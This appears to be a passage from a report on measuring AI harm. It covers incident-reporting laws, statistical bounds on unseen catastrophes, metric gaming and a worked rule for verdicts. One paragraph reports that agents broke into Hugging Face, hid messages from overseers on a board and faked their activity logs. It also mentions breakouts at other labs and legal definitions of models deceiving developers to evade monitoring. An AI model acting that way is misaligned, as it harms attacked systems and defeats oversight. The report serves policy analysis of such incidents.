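| To another method | All losses from a crime, with or without AI (late) | Police and banks | Yearly | Losses hold steady while reports that mention AI fall | Victims who don't report |

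Early indicators measure whether people could cause harm or are trying to, how strong safeguards are, and how many near misses occur, in which something goes wrong without serious harm. Late indicators count losses and injuries. They are better evidence of harm, but they can arrive too late to be useful. Abraham and colleagues found an average reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving cars, so a count made at the end of December would miss many incidents from the second half of the year.

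Early indicators and loss measures are most informative when they diverge. If early indicators worsen while losses stay flat, harm may follow later, or defences outside the models may be working. If early indicators improve while losses rise, use may have grown faster than safeguards improved, or the harm may come from somewhere the early indicators don't cover. Averaging all the indicators into one index would hide this divergence.

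There were warning signs before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The agents left one another secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack. A regulator that received reports of near misses might have had weeks to ask questions before the break-in.

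### What the law makes available

The EU requires companies to report some serious AI incidents, and so do California, New York and Illinois, the three states covered in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Law | Applies from | Who reports | Deadline | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No duty to publish |
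| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised yearly summary from 1 January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Developers above the same computing threshold | 72 hours | Developers need not publish their reports |

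The deadlines for high-risk systems come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The wording of Article 55 comes from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and California's rules come from the statute on Counsel Stack. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York adopted California's computing threshold. Both states have a category of large developers, which New York defines by revenue of $500 million, according to National Law Review.

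Companies probably have little to report under Article 73 yet, because the EU has delayed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The article's original start date was 2 August 2026. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the delayed rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in certain sensitive areas, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

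Even then, the record will leave out many older products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the high-risk requirements will cover a system on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it later. The exception is systems for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged to private employers for years. If employers chose it over newer tools because it was cheaper, harm would shift from products the official record covers to one it leaves out.

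The American laws apply to far fewer companies and incidents. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three states define a "critical safety incident" identically, and that three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

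Arnold and Llerena doubted that the attack on Hugging Face met all of these conditions. In August, a California official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either. The companies disclosed these incidents themselves, but voluntary disclosure is incomplete. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI's agents to a previously unreported hijacking of a German website in May.

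When a developer has to report an incident, California requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York will require the same four things, according to IRMI. These reports don't include a measure of exposure, so a regulator could count incidents but not calculate a harm rate.

Adding up the official counts could also overstate the number of incidents, because the same incident could qualify in California, New York and Illinois, and nobody could remove the duplicates from anonymised summaries. If two states each counted three incidents, there could have been anywhere from three to six distinct incidents. New York's count will start from zero in January 2027, so its first reports won't be evidence that danger has risen.

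The laws leave most routes of displacement unobserved:

- **Between models:** No developer can report what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. California encourages reports about models below its threshold but doesn't require them.
- **Between firms:** A user who leaves a cautious service for a careless one has not caused an incident, so nobody reports the move.
- **Onto deploying organisations:** Article 73 could reveal some of this harm, but only if someone notices it. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite figures showing that fewer than half of organisations monitor the AI they have in use, and only 9% of small firms do.
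- **Between countries:** Under Article 73, providers report to the authorities of the EU country where an incident occurred. If the harm moves outside the EU, it disappears from those reports.

Regulators see more of what happens inside developers than independent investigators do. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, large developers must send California summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so independent investigators can't use them.

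The rules may soon widen. In November 2026, California's government recommended more incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These proposals are not yet law. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of whatever most changes the understanding of risk, such as an unexpected ability or a failed safeguard, even if nobody was hurt. The most useful additions to the reports for tracking displacement would be the amount of use during the period and whether another service had already refused or banned the person responsible.

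By September 2027, the European Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for how providers monitor high-risk systems after release. The template could easily ask for the number of uses alongside the number of incidents.

### Harms that have never happened

Even for a catastrophe that has never occurred, a clean record can put an upper limit on the risk, provided the uses are independent and equally risky. If each use has a chance p of causing the event, the chance of n uses without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

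(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so for large n, p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After a million uses without an event, the rate could still be as high as about 3 per million. If use triples next year and the rate stays the same, the expected number of events could be as high as:

3 million uses × 3 per million = 9

Nine is the top of the range, not a forecast, and the true rate may be zero. But having no disasters this year does not rule out several next year.

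The upper bound depends heavily on what n counts. A billion conversations about recipes and homework provide almost no evidence about bioterrorism, because the relevant n is the number of capable people who seriously tried to use a model for it. If there were 20 such attempts and all failed, the upper bound on the chance of success is about 14% per attempt. If n counts years, five years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly risks above about 45%.

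Undetected events weaken the bound further. If investigators would find only half of the events, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ n. Abraham and colleagues call the first phase of their framework "no evidenced occurrence" for this reason, and warn against treating it as proof that no harm has occurred.

Changing capabilities are a more serious problem, because the bound assumes that next year's uses will be as risky as last year's. Suppose 900,000 of the million uses involved old models that could not have caused the catastrophe, and 100,000 involved a new one that might. The upper bound for the new model is 3 per 100,000, ten times the earlier bound. If all 3 million uses next year involve the new model, the expected number of events could be as high as 90. A model released next year would have no record, so its developer would have to rely on tests of what it can do and how well its safeguards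 resist attack.

Investigators can also write down in advance how a catastrophe might happen. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack, and makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first one. These predictions are hard to check until an attack happens, so it would be more useful to list the steps that would have to come first, such as someone removing a capable model's safeguards or ordering suspicious materials, and count how often they happen.

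### When an indicator becomes a target

An indicator often stops working once people are rewarded for improving it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A company judged on how often its model refuses dangerous requests can raise that rate by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. If the indicator is how long experts need to defeat the model's safeguards, the company can improve its result by fixing only the attacks those experts favour.

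Reporting laws can create the same incentive. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to assess risks less rigorously if it must report only what its assessments find and the law sets no minimum standard for them. The number of reports would then fall even though the risk had not.

Limits on AI capability could run into the same problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick for such limits:

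perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2.

Perplexity takes few resources to measure, and it can keep improving after models get perfect scores on ordinary tests. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in December that it is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable.

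A limit on perplexity could also shift risk without reducing it. A company close to the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and instead train the model by trial and error to carry out long tasks. The model might become much better at hacking while its perplexity hardly changed. Perplexity could still be useful alongside direct tests of dangerous abilities, but a limit based on perplexity alone would be too easy to get around.

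Pairing indicators makes them harder to game. If a company has to publish how often its models refuse both dangerous and harmless requests, refusing everything will improve the first figure and worsen the second. Outside testers can also keep some tests secret and replace them regularly, though changing a test makes it harder to compare results over time.

### A rule for reaching a verdict

An investigator should report that harm fell only if all four of these conditions hold:

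1. Total harm fell across the whole boundary by more than chance would explain.
2. Someone measured harm at the likely destinations.
3. The average severity of each harm did not rise.
4. Unobserved use is too small to reverse the result.

Otherwise, the verdict should be one of these:

| Verdict | When to give it |
|---|---|
| Moved | Harm fell where the measure applied and rose elsewhere by about as much, after allowing for the trend in a comparison group |
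| Rising | The number of harms rose across the boundary, or fewer harms did more damage in total |
| Cannot tell | Any other case, including one where evidence for a condition is missing |

If only part of the harm moved and the total still fell, the investigator should report that harm fell and say how much moved. The rule is meant to make it harder to report a fall than to report uncertainty, because a mistaken report of success could lead a company or government to stop looking for the harm.

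Suppose a company adds a safeguard against investment scams and an investigator collects these invented readings:

| Reading | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Scams using the company's service | 1,000 | 500 |
| Scams using rival services | 600 | 800 |
| Scams using open-weight models that other companies host | 200 | 250 |
| All observed scams | 1,800 | 1,550 |
| Average loss per scam | $2,000 | $1,950 |
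| Tasks run on private open-weight models | 10 million | 20 to 40 million |
| Capability lag | 7 months | 5 months |
| Expert time to defeat the safeguard | 2 hours | 8 hours |

Observed scams fell by 250, from 1,800 to 1,550. If scams occur independently, the standard error of that change is √(1,800 + 1,550), or about 58, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The investigator measured the main destinations that keep records, and the average loss fell slightly.

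The fourth condition fails. Private use grew by between 10 and 30 million tasks. If each million leads to between 5 and 15 scams, this growth added between 50 and 450 scams. The upper figure exceeds the observed fall of 250, so the verdict is "cannot tell". If a survey showed that private use grew by no more than 15 million tasks, the added scams would number at most 225, just below the observed fall, and the investigator could report a fall.

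The verdict would have been clearer with different counts. If scams on rival services had reached 1,300, the observed total would have risen to 2,050, and the verdict would be "rising" unless private use had become much safer. If they had reached 1,050, the total would have stayed at 1,800. The verdict would then be "moved" only if a comparison group showed that scams on rival services would not have risen anyway, and if private use were small enough to ignore.

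The early indicators don't change the conclusion about the past year, but they help assess the next one. The safeguard has become harder to defeat, while open-weight models have become a better alternative for the people it stops. More scams may therefore move to private models, so the investigator should start by improving the estimate of private use.

For a catastrophe that has never happened, the investigator would have to compare experts' estimates of its probability before and after the safeguard was introduced. If the two ranges of estimates overlap substantially, the investigator cannot tell whether the risk has fallen, even if every early indicator has improved.
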